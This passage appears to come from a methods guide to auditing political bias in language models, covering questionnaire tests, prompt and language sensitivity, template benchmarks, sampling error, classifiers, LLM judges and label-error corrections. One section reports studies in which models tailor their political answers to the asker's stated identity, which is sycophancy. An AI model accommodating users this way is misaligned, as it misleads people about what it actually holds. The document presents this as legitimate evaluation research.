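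The researchers then asked the same two models for blog posts, opinion pieces and other free text, while still requiring a clear stance. The usual answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral. No statement changed the other way, which suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with anything. A habit of agreeing looks like a political position on this test because Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of the 62 statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing. Someone who mildly agreed with all 62 would score (36 − 20) / 62, or about 0.26, to the right on their scale from −2 to 2.

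*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites research in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires. That agreement supports the finding about which way the models lean. But questionnaires with similar formats can share the same errors, and most models moved towards the centre in the Swiss referendums.

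### Three hundred versions of one test

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured how much the test's results depend on how an auditor gives it. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, and varied the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the options and the introduction. Trying every combination would have taken up to 134,400 versions of the test, so they chose 300 for each condition, spread evenly across the possibilities. They calculated the expected score from the probability that the model assigned to each of the four options, instead of drawing answers at random.

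The larger models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but their positions depended on the design. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The researchers don't take this as evidence that models adopt each country's politics, because the overall pattern stayed the same across languages. One introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this introduction was associated with a social score 0.59 to 3.12 points more authoritarian, depending on the model version.

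The order of the options can by itself produce a political score. If "strongly disagree" is listed first, a model that always picks the first option would score 4.36 on the authoritarian side. Debevc and colleagues therefore used four arrangements of the options and labels, which together cancel out any preference for a place in the list or a letter.

A model that ignores the statements scores zero on average, as a true centrist would. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to zero. Its most likely answer to a statement pointed towards the libertarian left 50% of the time, which is what chance would produce, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model. The small model's score therefore suggests that the test measured almost nothing, and an auditor would be wrong to report it as political moderation. A single run could also make a model that answers at random appear slanted,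 because under the researchers' scoring formula, random answers to one test typically give an economic score about two points from zero.

Some positions are much more stable. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international. They compared each model's answer to a direct question with its answers after an opposing argument, after arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in other languages. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. No model changed its answer that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified.

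Language mattered most in disputes between countries. On issues involving two languages, the stance reversed from one language to the other in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's claims in the Aegean when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues used three wordings for each method and sampled one answer to each at a fairly high temperature, so chance may have caused some of the changes. Many questions also offered options such as "Turkey, Greece", which may have discouraged neutral answers.

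### Who seems to be asking

Törnberg and Schimmel varied the person asking and kept the questions the same. They collected 30,990 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center quiz and Pew's opinion surveys. For 1,540 of the survey questions, they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered.

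They used the Wasserstein distance to decide which party an answer was closer to. It measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match another. Suppose a model picks the first of three ordered options, which 60%, 30% and 10% of Democrats and 10%, 30% and 60% of Republicans chose. To match the Democrats, 30% of the model's answer has to move one step and 10% has to move two, which takes 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 steps. Matching the Republicans takes 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 steps. Dividing by the maximum of 2 gives distances of 0.25 and 0.75, so the answer is closer to the Democrats.

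When the prompts included no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. Their answers were closer to Democrats' on 57–63% of the 1,540 survey questions. The researchers then took the 500 questions that divided the parties most and added a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Asker | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
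|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction lowered the models' figures by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of the six also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. The average shift was almost the same when the researchers collected three more rounds of answers and when they set the temperature to zero, so random variation can't explain it.

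The models also moved right, though less, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation. That claim is harder to read as a request to play a role than "As a conservative Republican", which a model might interpret as an instruction to answer like one. The effect is therefore at least partly accommodation, meaning that the models fit their answers to the person asking. Researchers call the general tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

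### Accommodation, a ceiling or a real lean

The models accommodated the conservative asker much more than the progressive one. On average, their answers moved 0.081 closer to Republicans for the conservative asker and only 0.010 closer to Democrats for the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that a bare survey question already implies a left-leaning asker, so a progressive introduction adds little. If so, part of the left lean in standard audits comes from the models accommodating this implied asker.

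They tested this by asking the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. On 30 very partisan questions with no introduction, 75% of the models' answers named the option Democrats favour and 11% named the one Republicans favour. The share naming the Democratic option rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

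A ceiling effect could explain much of the asymmetry without any imagined auditor. A model that already sides with Democrats on 70–77% of questions can rise by at most 23–30 points, but it can fall by 70 or more. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the progressive introduction covered about 58% of the available distance and the conservative one about 61%, so the two effects are fairly similar by this measure. The ratio of eight also depends on a very small denominator. When the researchers averaged four rounds of answers, the mean change in distance from Democrats for a progressive asker was 0.000 when rounded to three decimal places.

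Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a conservative asker (correlation 0.80). This counts against the idea that training has made left-leaning models resist conservative users. It is weaker evidence that models accommodate an imagined auditor, because a model that starts further left has more room to move right, and there were only six models.

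The same study contains good evidence that ordinary users would encounter the baseline lean. If the models leaned left only because they assumed an academic was asking, a different asker should remove most of the lean. Introducing the asker as "an ordinary American answering a survey" or as a retiree who had received a survey in the mail moved the answers only about 7% as far from Democrats as the conservative introduction did. Introducing the asker as a student doing civics homework made almost no difference.

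The 75% figure is also ambiguous, because a model that leans left may name the answer it would give itself. When the researchers asked the models to rate the default asker's ideology from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint of 4. The models expected the asker to want a Democratic answer but apparently did not describe the asker as a progressive.

An auditor can safely conclude that these models leaned left when the asker revealed no politics, and that their answers changed a lot when the asker claimed to be conservative. It is still unknown how much of the left lean comes from accommodation.

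### Party labels, opinions and loaded words

Few users say which party they support, so several studies from August and September 2026 use other cues. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates labels from opinions by using prompts that contain a label, an opinion, both or neither. Adapting to a label alone requires inferring what a person with that label believes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) uses more natural conversations in which users reveal their ideology through the opinions they express.

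The cue can also be in the question itself. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares the effects of contested terms, slanted premises and information about the user. For example, a question about "death tax" reform could move the answer to the right even if the user hasn't mentioned their politics.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the idea to international conflicts, with askers from either country and a neutral asker as a control, because any personal introduction might change a model's answer, whatever the nationality. Each pair of answers scores +1 if the analysis moves towards the asker's country, −1 if it moves away and 0 otherwise. The index is the average of these scores. If 120 of 256 pairs moved towards the asker's country and 40 moved away, it would be (120 − 40) / 256, or about 0.31.

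### Writing requests from real conversations

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) replaced the questionnaire with writing requests, which people often make to chatbots. They identified 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for such requests from 1.77 million opening prompts in five collections of real conversations. To make a template, annotators removed the topic and any words expressing a stance but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. For instance, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]".

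Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, so the full set contains

212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts

The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt from eight models current in late 2024. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also rated all the answers on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against.

When requests were neutral, every model took the same position in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. That position could be neutral, as it usually was for the ethics of abortion. GPT-4o-mini was consistently favourable or unfavourable on 111 issues, though few people would want balance on some of these, such as domestic violence. On the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on American voters, the models' positions were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats' and 0.8 away from Republicans',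 on a scale from −1 to 1. The voters were volunteers on a political website, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

The templates come from real use, but the average over them doesn't reflect how often people use each one. Röttger and colleagues removed duplicates from the 5,362 templates the annotators produced, so a common request such as "write an essay about" counts no more than a request for a "very bad and chaotic rap". An auditor who wants the average slant of the texts users receive would need to weight each template by its frequency.

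### When the template changes the stance

The phrase that fills a template's gap can also be slanted. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templates with complete prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 had written using real prompts as examples. The study included requests for writing, information and opinions on immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three international conflicts. Each method produced 2,700 prompts, and three language models rated the answers from −2 for one side to 2 for the other.

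When asked neutrally for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini averaged −1.63 with templates and −0.39 with the complete prompts, with the same raters for both. Negative numbers mean support for urgent action. The templates used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which implies that a response is needed. Across all the neutral settings, answers to templates were on average 0.48 from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for the complete prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total difference, and on several other topics the two methods gave almost the same results.

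We can't tell from this which method is closer to what users see, because Chalkidis had too few real prompts to measure the model's stance on them directly. Human judges found the complete prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templates less realistic. But one model generated all the complete prompts, so they may share that model's version of a neutral question.

The results also do not show that IssueBench is wrong by the same amount, because Chalkidis wrote new phrases to fill the gaps. But some of IssueBench's own neutral phrases have a similar weakness. One of the issues GPT-4o-mini wrote about most favourably was "helping the homeless", which is hard to oppose. The phrase "homelessness policy" might have produced more varied answers.

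Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, are more confident in artificial text. They put the names of politicians, countries and companies into otherwise identical sentences and measured how a model's labels changed. The resulting bias scores correlated with those from real text at 0.80 or higher in most comparisons. However, a correlation would not reveal a uniform shift, such as artificial text moving every politician 0.5 points to the left. Artificial text can therefore be good for ranking names and still be misleading about whether a model is neutral.

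Chalkidis found that GPT 5.4 mini mostly accommodated users who shared its usual lean, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel's models moved furthest for conservatives, against the models' usual lean. When the complete prompts asked for information and favoured more open immigration, GPT 5.4 mini moved 0.78 towards that side, but it stayed near zero when they favoured restrictions. The exception was AI adoption, where it moved towards both sides.

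Several differences between the studies could explain this. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the asker's party and required a choice, so a model could not give a balanced summary. Chalkidis let the opinion emerge from the request and allowed long answers. The starting points also differed, and a model that begins near zero has room to move in both directions. An auditor should therefore not assume that a result for one kind of cue applies to another.

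### How many prompts and how many answers

An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between trying more prompts and repeating the same ones. Suppose that an invented chatbot's average score varies between prompts with a variance of 0.04, and that its answers to any one prompt vary with a variance of 0.09. If the auditor draws *m* prompts at random and collects *n* answers to each, the standard error of the overall average is

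SE = √(0.04 / *m* + 0.09 / (*m* × *n*))

The table shows four ways to spend 100 answers.

| Prompts | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |

Asking one prompt 100 times does not reduce the error from variation between prompts. The auditor may not notice, because the standard error calculated from the 100 answers would be √(0.09 / 100) = 0.03, when the real one is about 0.20. If the chatbot's true average were −0.15, the audit could easily produce a positive estimate. That would be very unlikely with 50 prompts.

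Using 100 prompts once each is slightly more precise than using 50 twice (a standard error of 0.036 against 0.041). But the auditor needs at least two answers to some prompts to separate variation between prompts from random variation between answers to the same prompt. In a pilot with ten answers to each prompt, for example, the prompt averages might have a variance of 0.049. Random variation between answers accounts for 0.09 / 10 = 0.009 of this, which leaves 0.04 for the prompts themselves.

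The formula works only if the prompts are a fair sample of the uses the auditor cares about. The average over ten paraphrases of a request for the model's "view" gives little evidence about its slant in essays or news summaries. If the audit covers several issues, the issues are a sample too, and repeating prompts about taxes won't reduce the error from leaving out immigration.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging within one design reduces the variation from questions, wordings and repeated answers, but not the effect of the chosen temperature or scoring method. Averaging also doesn't remove the effect of a slanted phrase that every template shares. With the invented variances, 1,000 templates and five answers to each would give a standard error below 0.01, but the result could still be more than a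 point too far to one side, the size of the gap Chalkidis found on climate change.

### Why temperature zero doesn't help

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer. In the invented example, this would remove the variance of 0.09 between repeated answers but leave the 0.04 between prompts, so an audit with one prompt would still have a standard error of 0.20. The wording effects in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* all occurred at temperature zero. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that the phrasing of the prompt affected models' scores, while standard sampling settings had little influence.

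Setting the temperature to zero can even make the differences between prompts larger. Suppose agreeing with a statement scores 1 and disagreeing scores −1, and the model agrees with a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another. At a temperature of 1, the expected scores are 0.02 and −0.02. At temperature zero, the model always agrees under the first wording and always disagrees under the second, so the scores are 1 and −1.

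In the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested, lowering the temperature reduced the uncertainty within each prompt and increased the sensitivity to the prompt, while the total stayed roughly the same. An auditor who repeats one prompt at temperature zero would get identical answers and could mistake them for a firm political position. If the chatbot's users receive answers at a higher temperature, the audit should use that temperature.

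### Deciding whose answers to average

Averaging makes sense for accidental differences in wording, but differences between users may be exactly what an auditor wants to know about. Suppose that a chatbot scores −0.3 for users who sound progressive, −0.2 for those who reveal no politics and 0.2 for those who sound conservative. If these groups send 20%, 60% and 20% of the political prompts, the average is

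0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.14

If the same model runs in an app where the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%, its average score changes sign and becomes 0.03. Developers can estimate these shares from their own traffic, but outside auditors usually have to assume them. Auditors should therefore publish the score for each group so that readers can apply their own weights.

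## Scoring the text a model generates

After choosing prompts and collecting a model's answers, an auditor can treat the answers as a body of text, much like a newspaper's archive. The auditor can train word embeddings on it, count partisan phrases, run an ideology classifier or have another language model judge each answer. The first three methods come from research on human writers. Chatbots tend to write in a uniform register, hedge their claims, present both sides and sometimes refuse to answer, and these habits affect each method differently.

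| Method | Text it needs | What it can detect | Effect of presenting both sides | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Millions of words per model | Associations across many answers | Links each party to its critics' words as well as its own | Adds almost nothing |
| Phrase counts | Thousands of answers | Similarity to a party's vocabulary | Score depends on which side's arguments contain more listed phrases | Scores zero, like a neutral answer |
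| Ideology classifier | One answer, ideally several paragraphs | Similarity to the labelled training text | Score is often near the middle, but register can shift it | Gets a political score anyway |
| Model judge | One answer | Stance, balance and refusals | Judge can recognise balance, but judges differ in strictness | Can have its own category |

### Embeddings trained on the answers

Training an embedding takes far more text than most audits produce. The smallest collection that Walter and colleagues used for the German parliament had about 28 million words. At 300 words per answer, an auditor would need about 93,000 answers to match that, and would need a separate collection for each model or language compared.

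Extra answers also add less information than extra newspaper articles, because a model often reuses the same sentences. If thousands of answers about taxes contain "critics argue that it would hurt small businesses", the embedding will strongly link "critics" and "hurt" because of one repeated sentence. To see how much this matters, the auditor can retrain the embedding on random resamples of the prompts, keeping all answers to each prompt together.

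Balanced answers can also produce misleading associations. If most of the prompts proposed new government programmes, conservatives would appear in the answers mainly as opponents, and "conservatives" would end up near words such as "oppose" and "concerns". An association test that counts these words as negative would indicate hostility to conservatives, even though the choice of proposals caused the association. Including as many proposals to cut programmes as to create them would reduce the problem.

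### Comparing models with members of Congress

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) adapted Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase counts to text from 28 language models. Twenty were conversational models, six were base models, and two, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, had extra training on partisan text. Rozado took the 1,000 two-word phrases that most strongly distinguished each party in the *Congressional Record* from 2010 to 2022, leaving out phrases that are rare in the *New York Times*. Each model then wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures, a total of 5,160 texts.

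To compare a model's use of the phrases with each party's, Rozado calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of frequencies, *P* and *Q*, are from their average, *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The slant score is the model's divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model's phrases are closer to the Democrats'.

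All 20 conversational models were closer to the Democrats. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado also applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with AllSides ratings.

This is good evidence that the phrases can rank news outlets, but it doesn't show that a chatbot with a score of zero is neutral. A model that always wrote "estate tax" and never "death tax" would look strongly Democratic, even though "estate tax" is the ordinary name. In the 2005 counts, "estate tax" made up 85% of the Democrats' uses of the two names and 11% of the Republicans'. The model's divergence would therefore be 0.08 from the Democrats and 0.74 from the Republicans, giving it a score of −0.66.

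Rozado suggests that this may be happening on a larger scale. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones such as "fiscal year", which could also explain why RightwingGPT's score was so mild. The prompts may have added to the effect, because "voting rights" was both a topic and a Democratic phrase, so a model could move towards the Democrats just by repeating the question. An auditor can prevent this by not counting phrases that appear in the prompt. Comparing models with each other is safer than interpreting a model's distance from zero, because all the models wrote about the same topics and people.

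### Phrase counts and classifiers on Reddit

Phrase counts work poorly on short texts, many of which contain none of the phrases. Wang and colleagues used this method to score 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 people in Reddit's r/politics forum, rather than answers collected from a chatbot. The texts came from two six-month periods, starting in September 2021 and September 2022. Some users probably wrote comments with ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, but the researchers could only estimate which ones, from signs such as length and how predictable the words were.

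At least half of the texts scored exactly zero. The phrase scores had almost no agreement with the seven neural classifiers, though Wang and colleagues call the agreement modest. Each classifier explained between 0.0001% and 0.1% of the variation in the phrase scores, a correlation of about 0.001 to 0.03. The scores best matched a classifier trained on partisan speech or tweets, perhaps because the phrase list also came from politicians.

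The many zeros limit how high these correlations could be. A fairer test would average the scores over each author's comments or leave out texts with no listed phrases. As they stand, the comparisons give almost no support for using phrase counts to score individual comments.

One comment was definitely model-written, because the person who posted it said it came from ChatGPT. It discussed electing a Speaker of the House and listed options for "the Majority Party" and concessions that might win over "the Minority Party". Although the text mainly set out procedural options, its phrase score was 0.053, which is on the conservative side and about 1.5 standard deviations from the average.

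### Classifiers trained on other people's text

A classifier can score a single answer, but it has to assign a side or a probability to every text, even a refusal. Classifiers trained on one human source often fail on another, so they may also fail on a chatbot's prose. Tam's probe, for example, scored formal, organised answers as slightly more Republican.

The length of a text can also affect its score. BERT and similar models usually read at most 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. If the software cuts off the rest, a chatbot's answer that gives supporters' arguments before opponents' could be scored on the supporters' arguments alone. The auditor can split the answer into parts, but then has to decide how to combine their scores.

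*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* describes an earlier study in which Eibl and colleagues used a classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six pairs of encyclopaedia articles. Both encyclopaedias mostly leaned left, with Grokipedia somewhat to the right of Wikipedia. The difference is easier to trust than the shared left lean, because the encyclopaedic register could shift all the scores in the same direction. Six pairs are too few to describe either encyclopaedia as a whole.

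### A new probe for each model, language and topic

In *Clash of Languages*, William Yang Wang (2026) instead trained classifiers on the models' own writing. Eleven models from five countries wrote roughly 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, some pro, some con and some neutral. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang embedded the passages, trained a linear probe to separate pro from con, and used it to score the neutral ones.

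This largely fixes the problem with the shared-markers assumption. The probe learns how a particular model expresses support and opposition on a topic in one language, so the model doesn't have to write like a senator for the score to be meaningful. Features that the pro and con passages share, such as numbered points, don't help the probe tell them apart, so they should have little effect on the score.

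Interpreting the probe's scores still requires assuming that zero is neutral. The probe's midpoint, like any classifier's dividing line, depends on its training texts, which here the model writes itself. If the model hedges its arguments against a carbon tax more in one language than in another, the midpoint in the first language moves towards the pro-tax side. The same neutral passage could then be scored as favouring the tax in one language and opposing it in another.

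Wang found that the prompt's language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral passages' positions as the choice of model did. The models also shared much of their pattern across languages and topics, with a mean correlation of 0.61 between each model's profile and the average of the other ten. Switching to another model would therefore not remove most of the differences between languages.

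Uneven essays may account for some of these differences. In a separate test, 14.5% of the pairs of pro and con passages were asymmetric, concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and in the same direction for all the models. On those topics, the midpoint may have moved as well as the neutral passages.

The scores for individual combinations are also likely to be noisy. With 11 × 16 × 14 = 2,464 combinations, there are only about 30 passages for each. If a third of those were neutral, each probe would have been trained on only about 20. Averages over many combinations are more reliable than the score for one model on one topic in one language.

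How much language matters also depends on the issue and on which languages are compared. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 writing prompts in English and Chinese on 60 issues from American and Chinese news. It reports that language mattered most on issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while whether a model was American or Chinese was a better predictor on American governance and foreign policy. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2026) found very few significant differences between five Western languages, so language is unlikely to matter five times as much as the model in an audit that compares English with French.

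### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can classify a political position without relying on phrases typical of a party. Rozado had GPT-4o mini label the same policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The labels for RightwingGPT's recommendations mostly matched its conservative training, although its phrases had been only slightly Republican. The judge probably picked up positions that the phrase count missed. It also labelled the ordinary conversational models' recommendations as mostly left-leaning, which agreed with the phrase count.

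The audit in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* shows how much bias ratings can depend on which model gives them. Four models rated each article in 1,394 pairs about politicians on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. The table gives the percentage of articles each model rated neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
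| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four judges rated Wikipedia's articles neutral more often than Grokipedia's. But an audit using only Claude would have found about 85% of Grokipedia's articles biased, while one using only DeepSeek would have found about 16%. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.403. No human raters checked the articles, so we can't tell whether Claude was too strict or DeepSeek too lenient.

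The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered less than the choice of judge. The original prompt defined neutrality in terms similar to Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same.

The researchers compared the ratings with the expert scores for each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia's were more favourable to those from parties that support gay rights. Party ideology and differences between the judges together explained 22% of the variation in the ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia.

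Grok, the model behind Grokipedia, also rated Grokipedia as more biased, though by the smallest margin of the four. The researchers take this as evidence that the patterns come from the articles rather than the judges' biases. Grok's rating does make simple self-favouritism an unlikely explanation for the overall result. But all four judges could still share a mistake, such as treating a warm biography as biased when the politician's record justifies the praise.

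### Refusals and empty answers

Bruinsma and colleagues gave their judge a separate category for refusals, which made up 0.9% of the 146,350 usable answers about Swedish politics. They left refusals out of the average stance and reported them separately. Reporting refusals matters if a model refuses one side more often. A model that writes every essay in favour of a tax but refuses 40% of requests for essays against it could look balanced if the auditor scored only the finished essays.

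Another 1,952 answers were empty. Most came from DeepSeek, nearly always after it reached the output length limit. The researchers treated these as missing data, not refusals, and recommend requesting them again. An auditor should also check whether empty answers are more common on some topics, because leaving them out could then change the average.

An auditor can quickly check a judge by requesting one-sided text, because the auditor knows which side the text should take. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked for text against a proposal, the judge labelled 97–99% of the answers as opposing it, and when they asked for text in favour, it labelled 83–93% as supportive. The judge may have mislabelled some of the remaining answers, and in others the model may not have followed the request. A judge could also do well on such clear texts and still mislabel hedged ones. People have to label a random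 sample of ordinary answers to measure the judge's errors on them.

### Correcting for labelling errors

Suppose that a classifier labels 41% of a chatbot's answers as left-leaning. It correctly labels 90% of the answers that really lean left, which is its hit rate, *h*. It also wrongly labels some of the other answers as left-leaning, and the share of them that it gets wrong is its false-positive rate, *f*. If the true share of left-leaning answers is *θ*, the share with the label "left" is

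*p* = *hθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*)

Solving for the true share gives

*θ* = (*p* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose a classifier labels 41% of a chatbot's answers as left-leaning, and it detects 90% of the answers that do lean left. If its false-positive rate is 20%, the true share is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 30%. Out of 100 answers, the classifier finds 27 of the 30 that lean left and mislabels 14 of the other 70, for a total of 41. If the false-positive rate is 35%, the same 41% implies a true share of only (0.41 − 0.35) / (0.90 − 0.35), or about 11%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when a language model is the judge.

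*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two rates come from a set of answers that people have also labelled. Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the chatbot's answers at random, and people who can't see the classifier's labels find 60 that lean left. The classifier labelled 54 of those 60 as left-leaning, so its hit rate is 90%. It also labelled 28 of the other 140 as left-leaning, so its false-positive rate is 20%. The sample has to be random because the classifier would make errors less often on a set of only clear examples than on the full collection.

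### Combining human and machine labels

With a random sample, the auditor can also correct the overall share directly, without calculating the two rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to do this that gives valid confidence intervals whatever algorithm produced the labels. For an average, the formula in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) is

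estimate = average machine label + average of (human label − machine label)

The first average covers the full collection and the second covers the hand-labelled answers. If "left" counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the 6 "left" answers that the classifier missed each add 1 to the sum for the second average, and the 28 false positives each subtract 1. The correction is (6 − 28) / 200 = −0.11, and the estimate is 0.41 − 0.11 = 0.30, the same as before.

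Poor machine labels can make the result less precise than one based on the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the two invented classifiers, with 200 hand labels and many more machine labels.

| Method | 20% false positives (true share 30%) | 35% false positives (true share 11%) |
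|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±4.3 points |
| Formula with *h* and *f* | ±7.4 points | ±11.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.5 points | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.8 points | ±4.0 points |

The formula with *h* and *f* does worst in both cases. It divides by the difference between the two rates, which magnifies any error in them, and it ignores how many of the hand-labelled answers leaned left. Even PPI++ helps only moderately. With the better classifier, using it with 200 hand-labelled answers is as precise as hand-labelling about 350, but the worse classifier's labels add little, and an auditor with money left would do better to spend it on more human labels.

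Auditors often want to know how slant varies with the language or topic as well as its overall level. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this kind of question. It gives each answer a corrected score:

*Ỹ* = *g* + (*R* / *π*)(*Y* − *g*)

*g* is a prediction of the human label, based on the machine label and other information about the answer. *R* is 1 if a person labelled the answer and 0 otherwise, *Y* is that person's label, and *π* is the probability that the answer is chosen for hand-labelling. If the auditor labels 200 of 10,000 answers, *π* is 0.02. An answer that nobody labelled keeps its prediction, and each hand-labelled answer has its prediction error multiplied by 50, because it represents 50 answers. The auditor can then use the corrected scores in a regression on language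 or topic.

Answers don't all need the same probability of being chosen for hand-labeling, as long as each probability is known and above zero. An auditor could therefore hand-label a larger share of the answers about a rare topic without biasing the result.

Egami and colleagues show that the correction is needed even when machine labels are highly accurate. In one simulation, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals that ignored the errors contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction on real datasets, using 100 hand labels for each. In a dataset about misinformation, a language model labelled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but the share estimated from its uncorrected labels was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed almost all of this bias, and its intervals contained the true value about 96% of the time.

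These methods correct the machine labels towards the human ones, so they can't fix errors in the human labels. People may also disagree about which answers lean left. If Democrats call 20% of the sample left-leaning and Republicans call 40%, correcting towards each group's labels gives two estimates of the left-leaning share, and the auditor should publish both.

### Error rates differ between models

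Reusing one model's error rates for another would save a lot of hand-labelling, but it can make equally slanted models look different. Suppose two chatbots each lean left in 30% of their answers, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of those answers for both. Its false-positive rate is 20% for the first chatbot and 35% for the second, because the second's style resembles the left-leaning training text. The classifier would then label 41% of the first chatbot's answers and 51.5% of the second's as left-leaning. Correcting the second chatbot's share with the first's error rates would give (0.515 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 45%, which is 15 points too high.

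Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind when models judged whether other models had answered exam questions correctly. A perfect judge has an *h* − *f* of 1, and a judge whose labels carry no information has an *h* − *f* of 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large's *h* − *f* was 0.38 when it judged answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 when it judged answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear less accurate, with high apparent confidence.

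Fiedler recommends estimating *h* − *f* separately for each model and reporting it with its confidence interval. If the values clearly differ, the same error rates shouldn't be used for all the models. Similar values aren't enough to justify using the same rates, because a judge with rates of 90% and 20% has the same *h* − *f* as one with rates of 80% and 10%. In a political audit, the safest approach is to hand-label a random sample of each model's answers.

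## Allowing for fine-tuning and model updates

A slant score describes one version of a chatbot, and the developer can replace that version at any time. A version consists of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt, any search tool, and settings such as temperature, and changing any of these can change the answers. For example, if a chatbot starts searching the web before it answers, its summary of a tax bill will depend partly on which news sites the search returns, even though the weights are the same.

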